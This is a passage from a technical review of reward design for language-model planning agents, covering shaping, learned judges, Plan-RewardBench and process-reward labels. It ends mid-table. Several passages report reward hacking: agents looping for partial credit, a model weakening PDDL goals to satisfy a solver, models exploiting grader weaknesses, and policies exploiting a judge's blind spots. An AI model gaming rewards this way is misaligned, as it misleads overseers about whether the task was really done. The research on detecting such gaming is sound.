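R_format is 1 if the action follows the required syntax. R_red is −1 if the agent has gone round in a circle and 0 otherwise. R_acc is 1 if the action had the expected effect on the page, but a vision-language model makes that judgement, so this part is not rule-based. R_subgoal measures progress:

R_subgoal = L_min / (steps taken so far + fewest steps still needed)

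L_min is the length of the shortest route to the goal. If that route has six steps, and the agent has taken four and needs at least four more, R_subgoal is 6/(4 + 4) = 0.75. The factor α is between 2 and 5, which gives progress the most weight. The software takes the distances from the tree, so it may miss a shorter route that none of the attempts found.

A pointless action can still earn a positive reward under this formula. If the agent returns to an earlier page, it loses a point for repetition but can gain one for correct syntax, one for the expected effect and something more for progress. An agent trained to maximize this reward could raise its score by going in circles, like the boat in the racing game. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using the rewards only to compare actions taken on the same page, then pairing the better action with the worse one for a variant of DPO.

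Their variant also accounts for how much better the preferred action is, which ordinary DPO does not. It multiplies the loss for each pair by the difference between their rewards, divided by the standard deviation of all rewards on that page. If a page has only two recorded actions, however, the standard deviation is always half the difference, so the weight is 2 whether the choice was close or obvious. The weighting can therefore make a difference only within pages with three or more actions.

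On 300 tasks from 136 websites, the untrained Qwen3-14B model succeeded on 26.8%. Supervised training raised this to 31.8%, DPO with labels from the tree to 34.0% and the full method to 38.4%. On a second test of 50 Chinese shopping tasks, most of the gain came from supervised training, which raised success from 36.7% to 70.3%, while the full method reached 78.6%.

### Shaping a reward without changing the best policy

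Partial credit can change which policy gets the highest reward. *Planner-R1* argues that all its weightings have the same optimal policy, because an itinerary that meets every constraint gets the maximum reward under each of them. This is true for a policy that can always write such an itinerary, but the weightings may rank imperfect policies differently. Suppose one policy always breaks a single commonsense constraint and earns 2.875 each time under the weighting with the most partial credit. Another meets every constraint on 40% of requests and gets the format wrong on the rest, so it averages 0.4 × 5 = 2. That weighting gives the first policy a higher reward even though it never produces a fully correct itinerary, whereas the pass-or-fail weighting gives the second a higher reward.

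Potential-based shaping avoids this problem. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which policy is best. Developers choose a function Φ, the potential, that estimates how promising each state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a run of n steps, the discounted additions come to

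F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹F(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If Φ is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can change the initial state. The total reward of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

In Blocksworld, Φ could be minus the number of actions still needed. With γ = 1, lifting a block that has to move earns one point and putting it back where it was loses one point, so repeating the pair earns nothing. Unless developers set the potential to zero at the end of a run, shaping turns into ordinary partial credit. In a problem that needs six actions, a plan that stops one action short would then total −1 − (−6) = 5, compared with 6 for a complete plan.

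Because of this cancellation, all plans for the same problem receive the same bonus if the software sums the shaping rewards into a single score per plan. GRPO then removes that bonus when it subtracts the group's average. Correctly applied shaping can therefore help only if the training method credits individual steps.

*Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning* (Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) compared nine reward formulations on nine domains from the 2023 planning competition. The policies were small graph neural networks rather than language models, and they were tested on the same problems they had trained on. Potential-based shaping solved 41.6% of problems, while a simple reward at the end of each run solved 40.4%. The advantage came mainly from Blocksworld (70.2% against 62.9%) and Rovers (60.7% against 56.4%). Potential-based shaping did slightly worse in several other domains.

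Its solutions were also often much longer. This is consistent with the theory, because shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of plans. Without discounting, the reward at the end depended only on how many of the goal's conditions the final state met, not on the plan's length.

Rewarding each increase in the number of conditions met gave a solve rate of 39.5%, close to that of the simple reward. Similar results make sense because, without discounting, the increases add up to the final number minus the initial one, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

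One formulation is meant to favour shorter plans without giving up any part of the goal. At step t it adds δ/(t+2) − δ/(t+1), which sums to δ/(n+1) − δ over n steps. The penalty grows with the length of the plan but stays below δ, which is smaller than the reward for meeting one more condition. Despite this design, it solved only 38.9% of problems. Shuhailo and colleagues conclude that the choice among the better formulations made little difference in their setting. Some of the others did much worse, including DPO at 23.5%, which they attribute to too few training runs.

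### What outcome and process rewards can teach

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) compare the two kinds of reward mathematically. They treat planning as finding a path through a graph, where each node is a state and each edge is a legal action. For Blocksworld, each node is a possible arrangement of the blocks. A model receives a start and a goal and writes the path node by node.

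Their first results concern policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. If a correct path earns 1 and any other path earns 0, basic policy gradient is equivalent to supervised training on the correct paths the model has just written. It has an advantage over ordinary supervised training because the model explores, and as it improves, it finds correct paths that were missing from the original data. The equivalence is not exact for GRPO, which also makes below-average answers less likely.

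A pass-or-fail reward does nothing to keep a model using several correct paths, and Wang and colleagues prove that variety tends to decline even after every answer is correct. They tested this with a one-layer transformer on a graph of 100 nodes. Accuracy in training reached 100%, but the model eventually wrote only one path for each pair of start and goal, and its accuracy on new pairs fell. A penalty for drifting from the original model preserved variety but limited accuracy in training. Losing variety also removes the benefit of best-of-n selection, because the samples are all the same plan.

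The choice between outcome and process rewards matters most for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next step and which developers rarely use with language models. With an outcome reward, the estimates for a given goal all converge to the same number, so they no longer distinguish good steps from bad ones. In the experiment, accuracy fell almost to zero. The process reward that Wang and colleagues tested needs only two simple rules. The model gains a point when it reaches the goal and loses one for every step that doesn't follow an edge. The estimated value of a step then converges to

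A + R − 1

where A is 1 if the step is legal and R is 1 if the goal can still be reached from the new node. A legal step that keeps the goal within reach is worth 1, while a legal step into a dead end is worth 0. Neither rule mentions dead ends. Q-learning infers them by passing value back from the goal to the steps that lead there. Policy gradient has no such mechanism in its basic form, so adding the same two rules to GRPO may not have the same effect. The proof also assumes that the model's next step depends only on the current node and the goal, which is a strong simplification for a large language model.

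### What the rules miss

Unwritten requirements are an even bigger problem when the model writes the rules itself. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) had a model translate plain-language tasks into PDDL files and rewarded it when Fast Downward could solve the resulting problem. The model can earn this reward by making the task easier, for example by leaving out part of the goal.

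Training on the solver's verdict alone produced solvable files for 39.8% of tasks, but only 25.6% of tasks had files that were both solvable and faithful to the original task. For LLM+P, an earlier method that prompts a model to write the files without this training, the rates were 35.5% and 28.3%. LLM+P used the stronger GPT-4o model, which may account for part of the difference, but its faithful rate was still 27.1% in a separate test with the small model that the researchers used for their own method. Training on the verdict therefore seems to have made more files solvable without making more of them faithful. The most common fault in the solvable but unfaithful files was a weakened goal, at 38.4%.

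Zhang, Mao and colleagues then trained the same model to judge its files and repair the ones that failed. This raised the solving rate to 70.8% and the faithful rate to 66.3%. It isn't clear why the judge improved faithfulness so much, since it had only learned to predict whether the solver would succeed. Belcamino and colleagues' model couldn't weaken a goal, because it received finished PDDL files.

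Rules may also give too little feedback on hard problems. If one plan in a hundred succeeds, a group of three plans contains a success only 3% of the time, and a group of eight only 8%. Besides giving partial credit or starting with supervised training, developers can change which problems the model trains on. *SLoSa* begins with problems that need only a few more steps and moves on to longer ones. Ning and colleagues save the requests on which every attempt failed and retry them later, when the model may have improved. They also discard groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 or less. With eight pass-or-fail rewards, a single success gives a standard deviation of 0.33, so this discards only groups in which all the rewards are the same. None of these methods helps with a problem that the model never solves.

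Even a checker with the right conditions can have loopholes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models with tool access and found that the rate at which they exploited weaknesses in their tasks or the grading ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

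## How does a learned model judge a plan, and how often is it right?

A learned model can lower a plan's score for a fault that no rule covers, but it can also miss a fault or penalize one that isn't there. Developers build these models in several ways, and the choice affects what the score means.

### Scorers, critics and graders

A scalar scorer produces one number per plan. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the last token into a number. They train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The Bradley-Terry model of preferences turns the two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability that A wins:

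P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

The loss for each pair is then

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

DPO uses the same formula, with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores.

Suppose a traveller prefers itinerary A to itinerary B, and the two differ only in that A visits the museum on a day it is open and B on a day it is closed. If the scorer gives A 1.2 and B 0.4, the probability that A wins is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If it swaps the scores, the probability is 0.31 and the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores in the right direction more than twice as hard. Once A leads by three points, the loss is 0.05 and the pair has little further effect on training.

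The label records which plan was preferred but not why. If the preferred plans in the training set also tend to be longer, the scorer may learn to reward length. The scores also have no fixed zero, because 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. Training does not make a score of 2 for a trip to Lisbon comparable with a score of 2 for a trip to Rome.

Developers can instead train a scorer on single plans, each labeled as a success or failure. Lambert calls this an outcome reward model. It estimates the probability of success, so if the estimates are well calibrated, a score of 0.5 should mean an even chance of success on any task.

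A generative judge writes a critique before giving its verdict. Developers have trained some models specifically for this, such as RRM-32B, which reasons in text about two answers and chooses one. People can check the critique for mistakes, which they can't do with a bare score, but writing it takes more computation.

The simplest option is to prompt a general model to grade plans. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), GPT-4o grades the runs of tool-using agents. A score above 7 counts as success, 4 to 7 as partial success and anything lower as failure. To keep the prompt short, the software cuts each tool's reply to 500 characters, so GPT-4o cannot use a detail, such as a museum's closing day, that comes later in the reply.

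### From WebRL's judge to its successors

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which trains agents to carry out tasks on websites, is a well-known early example of a trained judge. Programs could check the tasks in its benchmark, but not the new tasks that the method generates from ones the agent has failed. *WebRL* therefore trains a model with 8 billion parameters to judge runs, using runs that the programs had already labelled. Those labels make it a borderline case between a learned and a data-derived reward.

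The judge receives the instruction, the agent's past actions and the HTML of the final page. The reward is 1 if the judge assigns a higher probability to answering "YES" than "NO", and 0 otherwise. Qi and colleagues leave out earlier pages because web pages are long, so the judge can miss anything that appeared only in the middle of a run.

On 100 runs that people had labelled, the judge was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4-Turbo given the same input. That was accurate enough to train on. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate was 20.6% after supervised training and 42.4% after WebRL.

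Newer projects have mostly replaced this kind of judge with larger general models that also receive screenshots. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train agents on live websites, with GPT-4.1 as the default judge. A typical training run needs 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545. To avoid this cost, they trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reproduce GPT-4.1's explanations and verdicts on 12,500 agent runs. Agents trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge had an average success rate of 68.4%, compared with 68.3% for those trained with the smaller judge. A model of similar size without this training worked poorly as a judge because the agent learned to exploit its mistakes.

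The small judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new runs. That figure doesn't show how often either was right, and the small judge has probably inherited some of GPT-4.1's errors.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, put more work into the procedure around the model. Their judge writes its criteria from the task alone, so that it can't fit them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot from the agent's run for relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. A separate pass checks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra warranty in the shopping basket.

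The judge gives one score for how well the agent worked and a separate verdict on whether the user got the intended result. An agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login page can get the highest score for its work and still fail the task. Separating the two prevents training from penalising a planner for a sound plan that failed because a website was down.

Rosset and colleagues measured agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

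κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected if both sides gave their verdicts independently. Their judge reached a kappa of about 0.7, roughly the same as between people. It passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, while two older judges passed at least 22% and at least 45%. Rosset and colleagues credit the judge's design for the improvement, but it also runs on GPT-5.2, a newer model than the o4-mini and GPT-4o used by the older judges.

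*AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges that can go back to earlier screenshots and actions in long computer-use tasks, and concluded that this ability alone doesn't guarantee better judgement.

### Plan-RewardBench

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, the most direct test of how well models judge plans for using tools. It contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one.

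The pairs fall into four families. Complex planning has 484 pairs, which Wang and colleagues divide by difficulty and by whether the user speaks once or several times. Another 361 pairs concern recovery from errors such as a failed tool call. In 275 pairs, the available tools are irrelevant or the necessary one is missing. The last 51 concern requests the agent should refuse.

A useful test needs bad trajectories that look good. Wang and colleagues obtained them in three ways:

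- They ran several models on each task and kept the mistakes that occurred naturally. Such natural runs make up 70% of all the trajectories.
- They used programs to insert particular faults, such as a dropped constraint, a wrong budget figure or an identical retry after an error.
- They had a language model make small edits to some of the best trajectories. The edits changed only the text that the user would read and left the recorded tool calls and replies alone, so a trajectory might end with an answer that ignores an updated constraint.

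Three judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 against written criteria, and software took the median. In planning, a trajectory got a 1 if it attributed a fact to a tool that never returned it, while one or two redundant calls lowered the score by only one point. Trajectories were reviewed further when the judges differed by two points or more, or disagreed about a critical fault. Wang and colleagues then paired stronger trajectories with weaker ones, had models compare them, and kept only the pairs where the comparison matched the scores.

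They tested 21 judges. Scalar scorers rated each trajectory separately, while generative and prompted judges compared the two. Each comparison ran twice, with the order reversed the second time, so a judge that always chose the first trajectory would score 50%.

| Judge | Type | Hard multi-turn planning | Easy single-turn planning | Error recovery | Refusal | Irrelevant or missing tools | Average |
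|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | prompted | 68.77% | 84.55% | 73.75% | 55.88% | 63.73% | 69.96% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 65.03% | 79.86% | 69.78% | 58.53% | 66.91% | 69.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | prompted | 47.53% | 81.08% | 67.31% | 78.43% | 75.55% | 69.07% |
| GPT-5 | prompted | 45.82% | 83.85% | 69.39% | 84.80% | 69.73% | 68.54% |
| Qwen3-4B | prompted | 60.21% | 76.56% | 68.70% | 57.35% | 60.27% | 67.40% |
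| RRM-32B | generative | 62.10% | 75.22% | 67.15% | 60.30% | 61.15% | 66.45% |

The average also includes two other planning groups. It weights all seven groups equally, so the 51 refusal pairs count as much as the 361 recovery pairs. Nine judges scored within 1.5 points of one another, too close to rank them given the number of pairs. Larger judges weren't always more accurate. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, came within about a point of GPT-5, while a scalar scorer with 27 billion averaged only 52.78%.

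Accuracy varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but scored only 45.82% on hard multi-turn planning, where Qwen-Plus reached 68.77%. That group has 73 pairs, so GPT-5's score is consistent with guessing, but the gap between the two models is probably too large to be chance. The overall ranking is therefore little help in choosing a judge for long planning conversations.

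Accuracy was fairly stable on inputs of under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The result for inputs beyond 32,000 tokens probably comes from few pairs, because the longest trajectory has 29,622 tokens, including the tool descriptions, and the average is below 7,000 in every group. Only a judge that receives both trajectories at once could get more than 32,000 tokens.

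Language-model judges averaged 65.8% on trajectories of more than 30 turns, compared with 60.2% on those with five turns or fewer, while scalar scorers fell to 52.0% on the longer trajectories. Long conversations therefore seem to be a bigger problem for scalar scorers, and very long inputs a bigger problem for judges that compare two trajectories.

### Four error patterns

Wang and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes and describe four recurring patterns, without giving their frequencies.

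When an agent should refuse a request, judges often rated "I lack the tools" above a refusal on grounds of safety, even though an agent that gives the first answer might comply once it had the tools. They also tended to miss a harmful final step if it followed a long series of harmless, successful ones.

In planning tasks, weaker judges missed changes to the user's constraints. If a traveller cuts the budget from $900 to $600 mid-conversation, such a judge may rate an agent that completes the $900 plan higher than one that adapts, because it gives credit for completed tool calls even when they no longer serve the request.

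When no tool was needed, judges also often gave a lower score to an agent that answered directly than to one that called irrelevant tools first. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its score by adding needless tool calls.

After a tool error, judges had trouble distinguishing a retry that corrected the cause from one that repeated the same failed call, and they often rewarded the repeated call. A program could easily detect an identical call, so developers don't have to leave that check to the judge.

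In three of these patterns, the judge rewards visible activity, such as completed steps, extra calls or another attempt, and gives too little weight to whether it helps. This fits the weakness at judging progress that Huang and colleagues found.

### How reliable are the benchmark's labels?

An accuracy of 70% means that a model agreed with 70% of the benchmark's labels, which come from other language models. The labelling panel had three judges, but the published list of labelling models includes only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. The labelling models might share blind spots with the models being tested.

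Wang and colleagues also asked two people to compare 291 of the pairs independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86 for refusals, 0.81 for irrelevant or missing tools, 0.75 for error recovery and 0.71 for planning. If each answer was equally common, a kappa of 0.71 means that they chose the same planning trajectory about 86% of the time. People can therefore apply the criteria fairly consistently, though they disagree on some pairs. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often the two people agreed with the labels, so the audit can't establish that the labels are right.

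The low scores on hard multi-turn planning deserve particular caution. The final check kept only pairs on which the labelling models confirmed the label, yet the closely related GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the labels less than half the time. Either small differences between models strongly affect judgments on these pairs, or some of the labels are doubtful. People checked only 80 of the 484 planning pairs, so the audit can hardly settle which explanation is right.

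Wang and colleagues kept the models that generated trajectories separate from those that labelled them, but Qwen-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1 both generated trajectories and were tested as judges. It isn't clear whether this helped or hurt them.

These problems don't mean that the judges are better than they appear, because the benchmark's criteria are reasonable and the judges' error patterns would be faults under almost any labels. But the 70% figure applies only to pairs chosen to be confusing, and a judge would probably do better at telling a random good plan from a random bad one.

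### Models checking their own plans

Earlier tests on PDDL problems, where VAL provides exact labels, raised doubts about language models as judges of plans. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 judged 100 of its own Blocksworld plans, 61 of them correctly. It recognised 54 of the 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 more thoroughly. In Blocksworld, it accepted 19% of invalid plans and rejected 15% of valid ones. The error counts in the paper's table imply an accuracy of 82.4%, but the table lists 71.8%. When misleading words replaced the names of the actions and relations, GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. Its accuracy was still 79.6% because most plans were invalid, and rejecting every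 plan would have scored 79.4%.

Stechly and colleagues also let GPT-4 revise its plans after each critique, for up to 15 rounds. In Blocksworld, this raised the share of solved problems from 40% to 55%. When GPT-4 instead generated up to 15 plans without any critique and VAL picked out a valid one, it solved 68%. GPT-4 solved 60% of the Blocksworld problems when VAL only reported that a plan was wrong, and 87% when VAL also identified the first error. This difference suggests that the content of a critique matters, although Stechly and colleagues conclude that it matters little.

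Repeated checking makes false approvals more damaging. If a judge has a 19% chance of passing each invalid plan, and the planner keeps producing invalid plans, the judge has about an 88% chance of passing at least one within ten rounds, assuming its errors are independent.

Part of the weakness came from how researchers prompted the models. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the domain definition and told it to look up each action's preconditions, check them and write out the resulting state. On Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, these checks raised the share of solved problems from about 56% to 79.5%. A general instruction to verify the plan, without the definition or the detailed steps, raised it only to 57.5%.

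On easier problems with three to five blocks, the same model rose from 49.8% to 89.3% when it also took a vote among five separate critiques. It reached 91.5% with VAL as the judge. The gap was wider on the larger problems, where the model reached 79.5% by checking itself without a vote and 92.7% with VAL. Most of the model's remaining errors as a judge were still approvals of invalid plans.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and there seem to be no similar tests of 2026 models on PDDL plans. The newer models probably do much better, because checking a complete plan only requires tracking each action's preconditions and effects, and Huang and colleagues found that this ability grows with model size. However, VAL can already check such plans exactly and with little compute, so the accuracy of learned judges matters more where no complete formal description exists.

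### Newer judges on single runs

Several 2026 studies report that judges are much more accurate at deciding whether a single run succeeded than they are on Plan-RewardBench. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), three people rated 960 computer-use runs without knowing the judge's scores. Their agreement with the judge was 97.0% (kappa 0.94) after the results were weighted to match the actual share of runs the judge accepts. Every run the judge had accepted was at least a partial success. These results don't contradict those from Plan-RewardBench, which deliberately uses confusing pairs, while an ordinary sample of runs includes clear successes and clear failures.

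In *ParaAgent* (2026), a prompted Qwen3 model provides part of the training reward for agents that call several tools at once. On 100 trajectories, it agreed with human labels 89% of the time for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility. These were "gold" trajectories, which suggests that most were good. A judge that approved nearly everything might also have scored well, so the test is weak evidence of how the judge handles bad trajectories.

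High agreement can also mislead when most runs fail. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) tested the judge WebJudge on runs of 500 tasks and found 90.0% agreement with experts, but an F1 score of only 77.4%. F1 combines precision, the share of accepted runs that succeeded, with recall, the share of successful runs that the judge accepted. It ignores failures that the judge correctly rejected. If both figures describe the same 500 runs, only 17% to 27% of the runs succeeded, and a judge that rejected every run would have been right at least 73% of the time.

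During training, a false rejection wastes a good run, while a false approval rewards a bad one. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), language models that judged web agents from text alone had 77% to 89% precision but only 35% to 65% recall, so they rejected many successful runs.

### What 70% on pairs means for a single plan

A judge that picks the better of two plans 70% of the time may be less accurate at deciding whether a single plan is good enough. If the scores of good and bad plans follow normal distributions with the same spread, and a good plan outscores a bad one 70% of the time, the two averages are about 0.74 standard deviations apart. With a threshold halfway between them, the judge classifies 64% of single plans correctly.

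The result is worse if valid plans are rare. This judge accepts 64% of valid plans and 36% of invalid ones, so if one plan in five is valid, only about 31% of the plans it accepts are valid. A developer who used it to choose training examples would collect more than twice as many invalid plans as valid ones. Raising the threshold would improve the ratio but leave fewer examples.

This calculation still assumes that one threshold works for every task, but a scorer trained with the Bradley-Terry loss has no common scale across tasks, so it may score every plan for one request higher than any plan for another. Plan-RewardBench can't reveal this fault because it only compares plans for the same request. Wang and colleagues suspect that prompted judges would be fragile when giving absolute scores, although they tested those judges only on pairs. Qu and colleagues' travel study gives some support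 to this view, since scoring plans separately produced many ties.

A shifting scale matters less when the training method compares plans for the same request. GRPO removes any bonus that all of those plans share, but dividing by the standard deviation of their scores can magnify noise. If a scalar scorer gives eight equally good plans scores between 0.71 and 0.74, GRPO turns these differences into advantages as large as those it would assign if some plans had succeeded and others had failed.

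Best-of-n selection also needs only a ranking, and here a judge with 70% accuracy can help noticeably. Wang and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters produce four trajectories for each task in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark with its own scoring program. Picking one of the four at random scored 49.32, and always picking the best would have scored 61.47. With Qwen-Plus as the judge, the score was 55.14, almost half of the possible gain. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar scorer with 66.46% on Plan-RewardBench, reached 52.13, about a quarter of the gain. Llama-3.2-8B, which had done little better than chance on the pairs, reached 49.41, about the same as picking at random.

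## How can rewards be derived from trajectories and classical planners?

Training a judge requires labelled examples, which usually come from people or other language models. Software can also produce the labels, without anyone judging a plan, if it has another way to determine what worked, such as a program that checks finished plans, an environment in which an agent can act, or a formal description of the problem that a classical planner can solve.

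### Counting successful continuations

The best-known method comes from mathematics. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a reasoning step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they had a language model, the completer, finish the solution N times from that step, and compared each final answer with the known one. The soft estimate is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the hard estimate is 1 if any does and 0 otherwise. With eight continuations per step, they labelled about 440,000 solutions and trained a PRM on the hard estimates.

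The same procedure would work for a formal planning problem, with VAL in place of the answer key. Take the four blocks again, with A on B, D on C, and the goal of having B on C. After the step "unstack A from B", the completer writes eight continuations, and VAL accepts six of the resulting plans. The soft estimate is 6/8 = 0.75, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15

The completer's true success rate from this state could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations, and eight per step already takes a lot of compute. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *SCAN* that a ten-step solution then needs 80 continuations.

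The hard estimate for this step is 1, and it would still be 1 if only one continuation had succeeded. Sampling more continuations makes it more likely that a weak step is labelled good by luck. A step from which the completer succeeds 5% of the time has a 19% chance of being labelled good with four continuations and a 34% chance with eight. This fits the results in *Math-Shepherd*, which checked the hard estimate against hand labels for 160 steps. The estimate was right for 86% of the steps with four continuations, but its accuracy fell with more. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps labelled good because of very few successes act like mislabelled bad steps and harm training.

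Even so, the labels were good enough to train on. Reinforcement learning with the step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using a reward for the whole solution.

### What the count measures

The count measures how often the completer can reach the goal from a given state, not whether the step was right. Unstacking A is a correct first move, but a weak completer might fail in seven of the eight continuations and give it 0.125. A strong completer overrates pointless moves instead. If the plan next stacks A on D, A is in the way and has to be moved again. The goal can still be reached from every arrangement in Blocksworld, so a flawless completer succeeds all eight times, and the pointless move scores 1.0, the same as the best one.

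Both kinds of error are common in mathematics. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard estimates from seven completers with human labels. The estimates matched the labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger completers did no better. Wrong steps got good labels when the completer later corrected itself, and right steps got bad ones when it later failed. The 86% in *Math-Shepherd* came from a small sample of easier problems.

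Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a network trained on such labels as closer to a value model, which predicts future success, than to a PRM, which judges the current step. They trained the same model on labels from three sources, then tested how well each version found the first error in a solution and how often it picked a correct answer from eight.

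| Source of the step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking one of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the tests, although the differences in the last column are small and a simple majority vote among the eight answers did slightly better, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. The second test counts picking such a solution as a success, so detecting the faulty steps does not improve a scorer's result.

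Predicting success is less of a defect in planning than in mathematics, because a program can check whether an action is legal but can't easily tell whether the goal is still within reach. If the completer will also carry out the plan, its own chance of success is arguably the right thing to measure. But the labels go out of date as the model improves, and they may be wrong for a different model. Faulty steps also matter more when actions have lasting effects. For example, an agent that books the wrong hotel and then cancels it may still produce a valid itinerary, but the user may have to pay a cancellation fee.

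Researchers have tried several corrections. Xie and colleagues have a language model read each successful continuation and count it as a failure if a later step repaired the step being labelled. When a small model did the reading, agreement with human labels rose to between 67% and 69%. They then retrain the PRM several times, replacing labels that strongly conflict with its predictions. Together, the two corrections raised F1 on the error-finding test from 30.4 to 57.4. The experiments covered only mathematics, but in Blocksworld the first correction could catch the pointless move, because every successful continuation has to lift A off D again.

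Ding and colleagues adjust for the completer's ability by dividing the soft estimate for steps near the first apparent error by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, and capping the result at 1. If the completer solves the blocks problem from the start 75% of the time, a step with an estimate of 0.75 gets the full score because it has made the problem no harder. If the completer succeeds from the start 90% of the time, the same step gets 0.83. Zhang and colleagues keep only solutions for which the continuations and a language-model judge indicate the same first error. This discards about 60% of the data, but the resulting PRM finds errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

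### From step scores to ranked trajectories

Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of estimate to choose pairs for DPO in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*. They use "planning" to mean treating reasoning as a search through intermediate states. The tasks are logic questions and mathematics problems, so the results are only indirect evidence about plans of action.

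One method samples continuations from intermediate states, counts the successes, and trains a process reward model (PRM) to predict the count. A step's score is the predicted probability that at least a set number of continuations would succeed, and a trajectory's score is the product of its step scores. Ordinary pairs match a trajectory that reached the right answer with one that didn't. The PRM supplies additional pairs in which both trajectories reach the right answer but one scores clearly higher.

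On LogiQA-v2, a set of logic questions, the model scored 45.5% after supervised training, 53.1% after DPO with ordinary pairs and 55.5% with the additional ones. On ReClor, a second set, it scored 53.4%, 60.4% and 61.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing which answers were right, and the step scores added one or two points.

The additional pairs also seem to have changed how the model reasons. When both versions answered correctly, GPT-4 preferred the solutions of the model trained with step scores about two-thirds of the time and rated nearly 60% of them as more concise. Multiplying the scores probably contributed, because every extra step lowers the product. At 0.95 per step, ten steps score 0.60 and twenty score 0.36. In planning, this would discourage wasteful moves, but it could also favour a short plan that skips a useful check.

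Later work uses step estimates directly in reinforcement learning. *PROPA* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which concerns questions about images, uses the average success rate below each branch of a search tree as the reward for GRPO.

### ARMAP: turning wandering into examples

Counting successes requires a way to tell whether a continuation succeeded. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ARMAP*, do without one by choosing the goal after the agent has acted. Their method has five stages:

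1. A language model looks at the environment, such as a page of an online shop, and invents an instruction.
2. An agent tries to carry it out, producing a trajectory.
3. The language model summarises what the agent actually did and rewrites the instruction to match. An agent that was supposed to buy red shoes but bought blue ones has now succeeded at buying blue shoes.
4. The software changes some of the actions to produce a second trajectory that should fail the rewritten instruction.
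5. A small vision-language model, VILA-3B, learns to score the first trajectory above the second, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

Llama 3.1 70B generated 2,436 pairs for Webshop (online shopping), 4,064 for ScienceWorld (simulated school science experiments) and 37,885 for Game of 24 (an arithmetic puzzle). No person labels the pairs, but the labels depend on the language model's summaries. If a summary includes something the agent didn't do, the scorer trains on an attempt wrongly labelled as a success.

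The scorer then guides an agent whose weights don't change. Chen and colleagues tested it with best-of-n selection, Reflexion and Monte Carlo tree search. In Reflexion, the agent writes notes on its failed attempts before trying again. Monte Carlo tree search explores branches that score well or have had few visits. Each method could try up to ten trajectories, or 100 in Game of 24. The table gives average scores over the three environments.

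| Agent | One random run | One run, likeliest actions | Reflexion | Best-of-n | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
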